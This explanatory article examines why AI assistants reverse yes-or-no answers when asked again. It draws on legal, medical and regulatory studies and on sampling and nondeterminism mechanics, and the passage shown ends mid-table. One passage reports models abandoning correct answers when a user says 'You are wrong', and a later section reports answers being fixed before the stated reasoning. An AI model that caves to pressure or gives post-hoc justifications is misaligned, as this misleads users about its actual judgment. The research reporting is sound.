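# Should an AI assistant give a yes-or-no answer that it would reverse if asked again?

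## What does it mean that an assistant would reverse its answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text one fragment at a time. At each step, the model estimates which fragments could come next, and the assistant normally picks one partly at random. Two people who type the same question can therefore get differently worded replies. On some yes-or-no questions they get opposite answers, and neither is likely to notice because each sees only one reply.

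Suppose a person who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, has a headache and asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well. In one chat the assistant says yes, because a normal dose for a day or two is fine for most people. In another chat, asked in exactly the same words, it says no, because ibuprofen can make the blood-pressure medicine less effective and strain the kidneys. Each reply reads like considered advice. Whether an assistant should give a yes-or-no answer like this depends largely on why the replies differ.

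### From scores to a drawn word

The fragments are called tokens, and they can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, works through a single step. The model takes in all the text so far (the question, any hidden instructions and the reply up to that point) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that they are all positive and add up to one.

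A separate piece of software, the decoder, then draws the next token. In effect, it divides a line of length one into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The decoder appends this token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again with the new token included in its input.

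Temperature is a setting, *T*, that controls how much chance matters. The software divides every score by *T* before applying softmax, so the probability of token *i* with score *z*ᵢ is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. If the reply about ibuprofen were a single word, "yes" or "no", with a 0.70 chance of "yes" at temperature 1, that chance would be about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.60 at temperature 2.

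Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and each token drawn becomes part of the input for all the later ones. A reply that happens to open with the kidneys continues from there. The same is true of any long reasoning a model produces before it answers, because the decoder also draws that token by token. The chance of ending up at "yes" is therefore the combined probability of all the replies that would reach "yes". The model doesn't store this number, so the straightforward way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times.

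### Yes-share, stability and the chance of a reversal

Resampling means asking the same model the identical question again in a new conversation. The yes-share, *p*, is the probability that a resampled answer is "yes". Stability is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer, and it ranges from 50% to 100% on a yes-or-no question. A reversal is a resampled answer that contradicts the first one.

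Suppose the assistant answers the ibuprofen question "yes" 14 times and "no" 6 times in 20 runs. The estimate of *p* is 0.70, which is rough because there are so few runs, and stability is 70%. Someone who got a "yes" would have a 1 − *p* = 0.30 chance of getting a "no" on the next run, and someone who got a "no" would have a 0.70 chance of getting a "yes".

If the assistant says "yes" with probability *p* = 0.70, two fresh runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.42, because yes-then-no and no-then-yes each have probability *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21. This is also the average risk of reversal over everybody who asks, since seven in ten get a "yes" with a 0.30 chance of reversal and three in ten get a "no" with a 0.70 chance.

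| Yes-share *p* | Stability | Chance that a given "yes" is reversed | Chance that two fresh runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even at 90% stability, nearly one pair of users in five gets contradictory advice. Researchers have measured where real questions in law, medicine and science fall in this table.

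None of these numbers measures accuracy. With *p* at 0.70, the model is right in 70% of runs if the correct answer is "yes" and in 30% if it is "no", but its stability is the same either way.

### Why temperature zero does not remove reversals

The obvious remedy is to remove the random draw. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring token. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to pick the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same question then always gets the same reply.

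Hosted systems do not guarantee the same output every time. In an earlier reference for developers, Anthropic cautioned that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. Developers can no longer choose that setting with some newer models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature a developer may set, and Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the temperature setting.

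Even where temperature zero is available, an assistant can reverse its answer because of rounding. A computer chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 three times and ends at 1.00. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1.00 and the second makes 0.008, and their sum, 1.008, rounds up to 1.01.

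The order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on other users' requests, because a server collects requests from many users and processes them together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to one row of four numbers. When the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it between two processors to keep both busy, and they compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When the batch has four rows, there is enough work for both processors, so one processor takes the whole row and adds its numbers one after another. The same row may therefore have a sum that differs in the last digits. Horace He's post "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", published on Thinking Machines' blog *Connectionism* in September 2025, identified this dependence on batch size as the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying output. In the passage that Willison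 (2025) quotes, He traces the variation to server load, which changes constantly and so changes the batch size.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside a varying set of other prompts, on four open models and four kinds of chip, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, by similar amounts in every model, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Softmax explains this pattern. In a choice between two tokens, a small change in the scores shifts the probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The same rounding error therefore shifts an even choice about 25 times as far.

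Under greedy decoding, a small numerical shift changes the chosen word only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A slight change in the arithmetic reverses their order, and the text continues from the other word. A near-tie early in the reply, such as between two ways of starting a sentence about ibuprofen, can change everything after it, including the verdict.

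Caching can have the same effect even with no other users present. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This can also change the order of additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with greedy decoding and one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. For one small model, runs that reused results diverged from runs that recomputed them in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. Each episode was a long task of about ten requests, and any changed token counted as a divergence, so these are not reversal rates for single verdicts. In a companion test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong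 to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Engineers can make the additions run in the same order every time. A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it, and the request's position. Zhao and colleagues write this condition as *F*ₙ(*X*)ᵢ = *F*ₘ(*X*′)ⱼ whenever *x*ᵢ = *x*′ⱼ, where *F*ₙ processes a batch *X* of *n* requests and *F*ₘ a batch *X*′ of *m*. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) requires the outputs to match in every bit.

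Deterministic operation is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. Their own system recovers much of the loss by padding every batch to a fixed size. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why deterministic operation is still used mainly for debugging and verification, and seldom in live services. New code can also break determinism, and Bao and colleagues found that 19 of the 83 chip routines they examined, all written by AI agents, did so.

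Suppose a provider serves greedy replies on batch-invariant arithmetic. A one-word verdict with a "yes" probability of 0.51 and another with 0.99 now both come out as "yes" every time, so measured stability is 100% for each. The first is still nearly a tie, but the user has lost the one visible sign of it. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the pseudo-random draws, has much the same effect, since it repeats whichever verdict that seed happened to select.

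Joshi and colleagues conclude that deterministic inference hides a model's uncertainty and should not be the default aim. That seems right about greedy decoding, but the argument is weaker against batch invariance, because a batch-invariant server can still sample at temperature 1 with a new seed for each run. The spread of its replies then reflects the model's own probabilities without rounding noise, which makes *p* easier to measure.

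### Resampling, rewording and "are you sure?"

An assistant reverses its answer when it gives the opposite answer to an identical prompt in a fresh conversation. Users also see two other kinds of wavering that are easy to mistake for a reversal.

One kind of reversal happens when the question is reworded. "Is Advil OK with my lisinopril?" is about the same two medicines, but the model receives different tokens and computes different scores, so even a deterministic system may give a different verdict. Rewording is therefore a useful test, because it can expose a near-tie that greedy decoding hides.

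The other kind of reversal is giving way under pressure from the user. When a user replies "Are you sure?", the model's next input contains both its earlier answer and the user's doubt, so it may switch in response to the doubt. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked models that are now well out of date multiple-choice mathematics questions, then repeated the same follow-up nine times. When the follow-up was "You are wrong", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 41.0% to 29.1% at its lowest point. When 500 questions were repeated nine times with no such follow-up, accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points.

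So pressure itself has an effect. But the control doesn't show that plain repetition is harmless, because the models ran at temperature zero, and accuracy can stay steady while individual answers flip if as many become wrong as become right. The same researchers also tried reworded questions, but attached each one to a prompt such as "Think again", so the effect of rewording alone is unclear.

### Abstention, hedging and two tests of confidence

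An assistant whose verdict would often reverse can abstain or hedge instead of stating it flatly. Abstaining means declining to give a verdict, with or without an explanation or a referral, as when the assistant sends the person with the headache to a pharmacist. Hedging means giving the verdict and saying how uncertain it is, as in "probably yes, but I'm not confident".

Both call for some measure of confidence, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A measure is calibrated if answers held with confidence *q* are right a fraction *q* of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

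An assistant can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and it can have a high AUROC without being well calibrated. Imagine an assistant that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A second assistant also gets 60 right, but attaches 90% to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since all the answers it gave 80% are wrong, but its AUROC is 1, and withholding every answer below 85% would remove all 40 errors and nothing else. No threshold can help the first assistant, because any threshold would either let all 100 answers through or withhold them all.

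## How often do assistants reverse themselves on questions that matter?

### Appeals that divided the judges

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on hard questions with exactly two answers, drawn from 500 US federal Courts of Appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each party. They also had it change the names, because models had almost certainly seen the originals in training. Then they asked three models which party should prevail, 20 times per question, with the temperature set to zero and every other available setting chosen to prevent random variation.

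In 20 runs of each of the 500 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave at least one dissenting verdict on 53 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 252 (50.4%). All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them. A single dissent makes a question count as unstable, so fewer runs would have given lower percentages. A disproportionate number of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had a stability just under 100%, but Claude's were not concentrated there.

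The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, so the cases alone don't determine where a model is unstable. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if each model's unstable questions were unrelated to the others'. The correlation between any two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18. All three were stable on just 160 questions. A lawyer therefore can't identify the risky questions by legal difficulty alone, and switching to another model changes which questions are risky.

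A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments or interests. One of the 24 questions that every model answered inconsistently concerned free speech in advertising and commerce, where a restriction must be no more extensive than the state's interest requires. Some answers upheld the restriction because it passed this test, while others struck it down because it failed. This is thin evidence, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme don't report how many pairs the expert read, but it suggests that such reversals are hard to catch because neither answer contains a mistake.

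These cases also split the judges, so we can infer little from the percentages about routine legal questions. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on another kind of legal question: what a legal text would mean to an ordinary speaker. They found the models' judgments unstable and sensitive to subtle changes in the prompt.

### True or false: 719 research hypotheses

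In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They gave it the same prompt ten times, first in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The best-known figure from this work, 73%, is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times (72.9% in the paper). Washington State University's press statement, *AI gets a D*, is worded loosely enough that readers could take 73% for the share that got a consistent answer. GPT-5 mini judged another 13.9% incorrectly all ten times, so ChatGPT gave the same verdict throughout on 86.8% of the hypotheses and reversed itself at least once on about 13%. The year before, with GPT-3.5, it reversed itself on about 20%. Cicek told the university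 that several hypotheses had split five to five.

The other much-quoted number, 16.4%, is GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 13.6%, so ChatGPT called most of these hypotheses true in both versions. That lean towards "true" also bears on the consistency figure, because a model that called everything true would never reverse itself. A hypothesis that one study failed to support may still be true, as Cicek and colleagues partly concede, which weakens the accuracy figures but not the count of reversals.

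### Medical facts and patients' questions

Reversals are fairly rare when models answer from textbook knowledge. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 240 true-or-false questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, to four models in five rounds, three days apart, at temperature zero. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each gave identical answers in all five rounds on 93% to 95% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 86%. Each prompt contained ten questions, so these aren't quite tests of questions asked one at a time.

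Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) found even higher consistency, but in "decision models" rather than chat assistants. These are a new type of system that returns a choice from a fixed list and a probability for each option instead of a written reply. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, the researchers gave 13 decision models the same 1,273 four-option exam questions three times. Depending on the model, the choice was the same in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of the questions. The researchers ran the 15 ordinary language-model configurations only once, so the study provides no reversal rate for those.

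Xiao, Liao and colleagues tested assistants in conditions closer to ordinary use in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026). In July 2026 they typed 150 patients' questions about breathing problems into the public websites of three assistants, and repeated them in new conversations about ten days later. Physicians assessed all the replies without knowing which assistant had written each one. The two replies were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

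These figures aren't reversal rates, because the questions weren't all yes-or-no questions. Two runs will often miss a question on which the assistant wavers. The companies could also have changed their systems between the two rounds, so some differences may not be due to random sampling.

### Triage, treatment and orders

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 the notes from 50 simulated calls to a telephone triage service and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency. Over ten runs, its choice changed at least once on 10 of the 50 cases. It was right every time on 28 cases and wrong every time on 12. When the model could search the web, the number of cases on which its choice changed rose to 13.

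Pasting the relevant nursing guideline into the prompt was enough to reduce the number of cases on which the model's choice changed from 10 to 6. In the researchers' own system, the model answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions one at a time, such as whether a particular symptom is present, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a level of urgency. That system's result changed on 3 cases. The comparison favours it, because the researchers work for the company that developed it and each test case was written to probe a particular question in those guidelines.

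The form of the answer can matter as much as the criteria. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described an asthma attack to five models 25 times each. When asked to choose one of four lettered options, GPT-5.2 picked emergency care in 4 runs and something less urgent in 21. When asked to reply in its own words, it recommended emergency care in all 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care as a letter and always recommended it in prose. Repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed this reversal, because Gemini's answers were consistent within each format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

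This was one case, and other language models sorted the prose replies into the four categories. A model answering in prose can also avoid a flat verdict. In a second experiment with 60 cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that about 60% of free-text replies made urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, such as a glucose reading.

For yes-or-no decisions about treatment, the most detailed figures come from *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They took 16 invented patients through several stages of care, with six yes-or-no decisions for each, and repeated this ten times with Claude Haiku 4.5. Two runs disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution over controlled drugs. In an earlier pilot, the model recommended intensive care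 for a patient with signs of heart damage in one run but not in the next, given exactly the same text. Across six models, the overall disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Systems that act in steps have more chances to diverge. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, where they could order tests and medicines. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed in some way across five runs of the same task. In 28 tasks the runs differed in a coded value, dose or substance to be measured, and in 26 the model placed an order in some runs but not others. The other model, Qwen3-4B, was much steadier. Its orders differed in 10 of 20 tasks, and never in the codes, values or doses.

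Both are small open models in compressed form, and neither passed more than 31% of the tasks, so these numbers don't show how a leading model would behave in a hospital. More generally, a model can look consistent to someone who reads only its marks. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same failing mark even though the orders differed.

### The models of autumn 2026

The best repeat-run test of recent leading models is Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Models had to judge whether public US regulatory documents on blood glucose meters met particular requirements, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts to seven models five times in a day, through two services per model, and repeated this the next day.

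One requirement called for a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run and cited a study that used ten meters. In another run it answered "Not satisfied" and cited different studies in the same document. In the other three runs it answered "Cannot determine".

| Model | Prompts (of 70) with a changed label, developer's own service | Same, through a second service | Chance that two runs differ |
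|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 18 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 14 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 10 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 0–0.03 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0–0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers only the first day. It overstates reversals because it counts a move from "Satisfied" to "Cannot determine" as a change, though the two labels don't contradict each other. It also understates them, because five runs can miss reversals. By Suzuki's calculation, a model that gives five identical answers could still have up to a 45% chance of changing its answer on each run. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but its labels differed between the two days on one or two prompts. Suzuki works for a company that built a deterministic alternative, so it would be good for someone else to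 repeat the test. All three developers also now offer stronger models than the ones tested.

The evidence cited for a verdict changed more often than the verdict itself. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited different passages as evidence on 23. Someone who asks twice and gets "Satisfied" both times may still get two different justifications.

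### Which questions reverse

An average rate of reversal is a poor guide to any single question. In *Instability Floors*, Claude Haiku 4.5 made six decisions about each of 16 patients, ten times each, and two runs on the same question disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. But on 75 of the 96 questions, it gave the same answer in all ten runs. On the other 21, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time (374 of 945 pairs), close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

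*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that judge other models' answers. The share of verdicts that flipped varied about fortyfold between judges, mainly because some judges were inconsistent on many more items than others. On the items where a judge gave different verdicts across runs, the chance that two of its runs disagreed was always about 34% to 40%.

Some systems report a probability with each verdict, so researchers can check whether reversals happen mostly when the probability is near 50%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this check for Jev, a decision model that marked answers against a list of criteria. On one set of answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once in five passes. All of those verdicts had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

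Assistants sometimes reverse themselves because the arguments are balanced, as in the split appeals, and sometimes because the question is unclear. The least stable decision in *Instability Floors*, caution over controlled drugs, was the one for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Bellibatlu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the judgment was close or the model was reading a vague instruction in different ways. The triage results suggest that vagueness is a real cause, since the guideline made GPT-5.2 steadier on the same cases.

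A model may also reverse itself because it can barely detect the answer in the material it is given. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could tell if dental X-rays showed small mineral deposits inside the teeth. ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5% of the images, and Gemini for 37.5%. Agreement between runs was only slightly higher than if each model had said "yes" at its usual rate without looking at the image. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at that level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.11 for Gemini.

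Disagreement among human experts only weakly predicts reversals. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, raters scored the consistency of repeated answers about bone stress injuries from 1 to 3. The mean was 2.03 where experts had reached no consensus and 2.30 where they had, and the median was 2 for both. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put ethical questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations ten times each. The most common rating accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question. The models answered on five- or seven-point scales, so many of the changes may have been a single point. A model can answer a question the same way nearly every time even if people have argued over it for years, which is consistent with the low overlap between models on the split appeals.

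### Newer models and longer reasoning

Early models often changed their answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 gave a different response on 21% to 33% of 335 questions from one attempt to the next, while its total score stayed between 60% and 62%. The clearest evidence of improvement is the fall from 20% to 13% in the hypothesis study, because Cicek and colleagues used the same hypotheses and number of repeats both times. However, they compared only two models from one company.

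Newer models are not always more consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its label on 13 or 14 of Suzuki's prompts, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 4 or none. The older model had the advantage of running at temperature zero, a setting the newer one does not accept, but people who use the newer model still get its reversals.

The evidence that reasoning reduces reversals is stronger. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, on 50 of their appeals, chosen to span the range of GPT-4o's stability. It was unstable on 14 (28%, give or take 12 points), compared with 43% for GPT-4o on the full set, even though o1 ran at a fixed temperature of 1. Suzuki's test is more direct because it varied the amount of reasoning within the same model. He set reasoning to its lowest level in eight of his set-ups, and label changes became more frequent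 in seven. The number of prompts on which GPT-6 Luna changed its label rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's service and from 18 to 43 through Microsoft's. Some of Luna's calls also ran out of space before producing a usable answer, but label changes became more frequent in most of the other set-ups too.

Larger models aren't necessarily steadier either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 5% to 10% of its verdicts when judging other models' answers, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed at most 0.24%. In *Instability Floors*, the steadiest of the six models has 4 billion parameters and the least steady has 3.8 billion, making them the two smallest models whose size is known.

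## Why can the first words of a reply settle its verdict?

In Suzuki's tests, most models gave steadier answers when they reasoned at greater length first. Part of the reason is that, without that reasoning, a model can commit to an answer before it has written out any considerations. If the assistant opens its reply about ibuprofen with "Yes", it has not yet written anything about kidneys, doses or blood pressure. It could only weigh the question in the single computation that scored the first token, before the decoder drew "Yes" rather than "No".

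From then on, "Yes" is part of the input, and the model scores every later token as a continuation of a text that begins with that answer. In the human writing that models are trained on, "Yes" is usually followed by reasons for yes, so the model continues with the explanation that a normal dose for a day or two is fine for most people. If the decoder had drawn "No", the model would have continued with the paragraph about the kidneys. Two runs that differ in one early token can therefore produce confident arguments for opposite advice.

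If replies rarely retract their opening "Yes" or "No", that first word largely settles the verdict. Let *q* be the chance that a reply opens with "Yes", and *r* the chance that a reply later retracts its opening. The share of replies that end up at yes is then *p* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*. If *q* is 0.70 and one reply in twenty retracts its opening, *p* is 0.68, so the explanation after the first word hardly changes the odds of a yes, even if it runs to several paragraphs.

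This is early commitment, in which the model fixes its verdict before the reasoning that should produce it. It can happen in the text, as here, or in the model's internal state, where a reader can't see it.

### The snowballing experiment

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

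A model that gets one of these questions wrong has to support its answer with a claim that is easy to check, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight. The researchers tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.87%. Those scores don't measure general ability well, because all the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so a model that leans towards the other word will fail nearly the whole set.

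In one false claim, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. The researchers asked the same model about such claims in a new conversation. GPT-4 recognised 87.03% of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognised 67.37%. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked about Hale separately, it correctly said that he went to Bowdoin.

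A general lean towards "No" could explain part of this. On the prime number questions, the model's wrong verdict was "No", which was also the right answer to the follow-up question about a factor. But on the senator and flight questions, its wrong verdict was "Yes", so it had to switch to "No" to reject its own claim.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect early mistakes. These models are transformers, which run a fixed number of layers for each token. A transformer that must answer in one token can't solve the flight problem for maps of every size, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. This result is about problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't prove that 12 flights are too many for a one-token answer.

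When the researchers prompted the models to reason first by adding "Let's think step by step", the models got every senator question right, and the error rate fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But a mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong first answer. For example, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, then made up a third. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately.

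The main runs used greedy decoding, but error rates stayed similarly high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. If "yes" and "no" had been almost equally likely as the first word in most replies, sampling would have pulled the error rates towards 50%. So asking again would probably have produced the same mistake in most cases.

### How far this describes current models

Many assistants can now reason before they reply, so the first word the user sees no longer has to come from the model's first computation. The 2023 numbers don't apply to them. The tendency to build on an earlier mistake has lasted longer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct errors in their own output as readily as the same errors in someone else's text. Its "blind spot" measure is roughly the share of otherwise correctable errors that a model leaves uncorrected in its own text. It was 52.5% for Claude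 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could find the error, and a word that usually comes before a correction was enough to prompt them to do so. Larger models may not do better, since *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in them.

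None of these measurements covers the leading models of late 2026. But the conditions for snowballing return whenever a user turns reasoning off or a developer asks for the verdict before the explanation.

### Finding the token where a reply forks

The deciding token can come after the first one. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find it. They begin with one complete reply, the base path. At each position, they list the tokens the model was reasonably likely to write. For each token, they keep the text up to that point, insert the token, and have the model finish the reply many times. A second model extracts the final answer from each ending.

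This gives a distribution of final answers at each position. The share of answer *a* at position *t* is the sum, over the candidate tokens *w*, of the probability of *w* times the share of endings after *w* that reach *a*. Plotting these shares from left to right shows how likely each answer still was at each point in the reply. Bigelow and colleagues then use a statistical test to find sudden jumps in the shares, and they call a token that causes one a forking token.

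In one of the researchers' examples, the correct answer is the actress Robin Tunney. On GPT-3.5's base path, Tunney was the most common final answer, at a steady share, until token 34, when the distribution shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. If the researchers had looked only at the end of the reply, the model would have seemed almost certain of Mia Sara.

The probability a model gives its final answer can overstate its confidence, because that probability is close to 1 once the text has taken either branch. In another example, a reply about Britain's head of state that says the year is 2021 goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and one that says 2024 goes on to name King Charles. Some replies branched at tokens with almost no meaning, such as a punctuation mark or "that" instead of "who".

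Analysing one chain of reasoning with this method can take millions of tokens. With few sampled endings, it is hard to tell a fork from noise. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points with 20 endings and about 1.6 with 1,000.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, ran the larger version on two questions, with 1,000 endings for each candidate token. The curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. Most of the wobble in smaller samples was sampling noise, which shrank roughly with the square root of the number of endings, as chance alone would predict. This weakens the earlier paper's description of GPT-3.5 as chaotic from one token to the next.

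The analysis also needs fewer samples if the curve is flat between forks, because samples from neighbouring positions measure nearly the same thing and can be pooled. The researchers' software first locates the jumps and then averages within each flat stretch. They estimate that this reduces the number of samples needed about fifteenfold within the flat stretches, but only about fourfold if the forks are to stay as easy to locate. At the largest forks, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. The main tests used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so the reduction may not be the same for a long reply from a leading model.

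### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Always putting the reasoning before the "Yes" or "No" may not fully solve the problem, because a model may lean heavily towards one answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for that lean in the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They gave each of five small open models four kinds of question with two possible answers, and instructed it to reason before answering.

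They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier. For each type of question, they took the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. They averaged these separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new question scores higher the more closely its activations point in that direction. The AUC in the table is again AUROC, here measuring how well the score separates questions the model will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no".

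| What the model had to judge | AUC before any reasoning, across five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is socially acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Whether a sentence contains an anachronism | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points |
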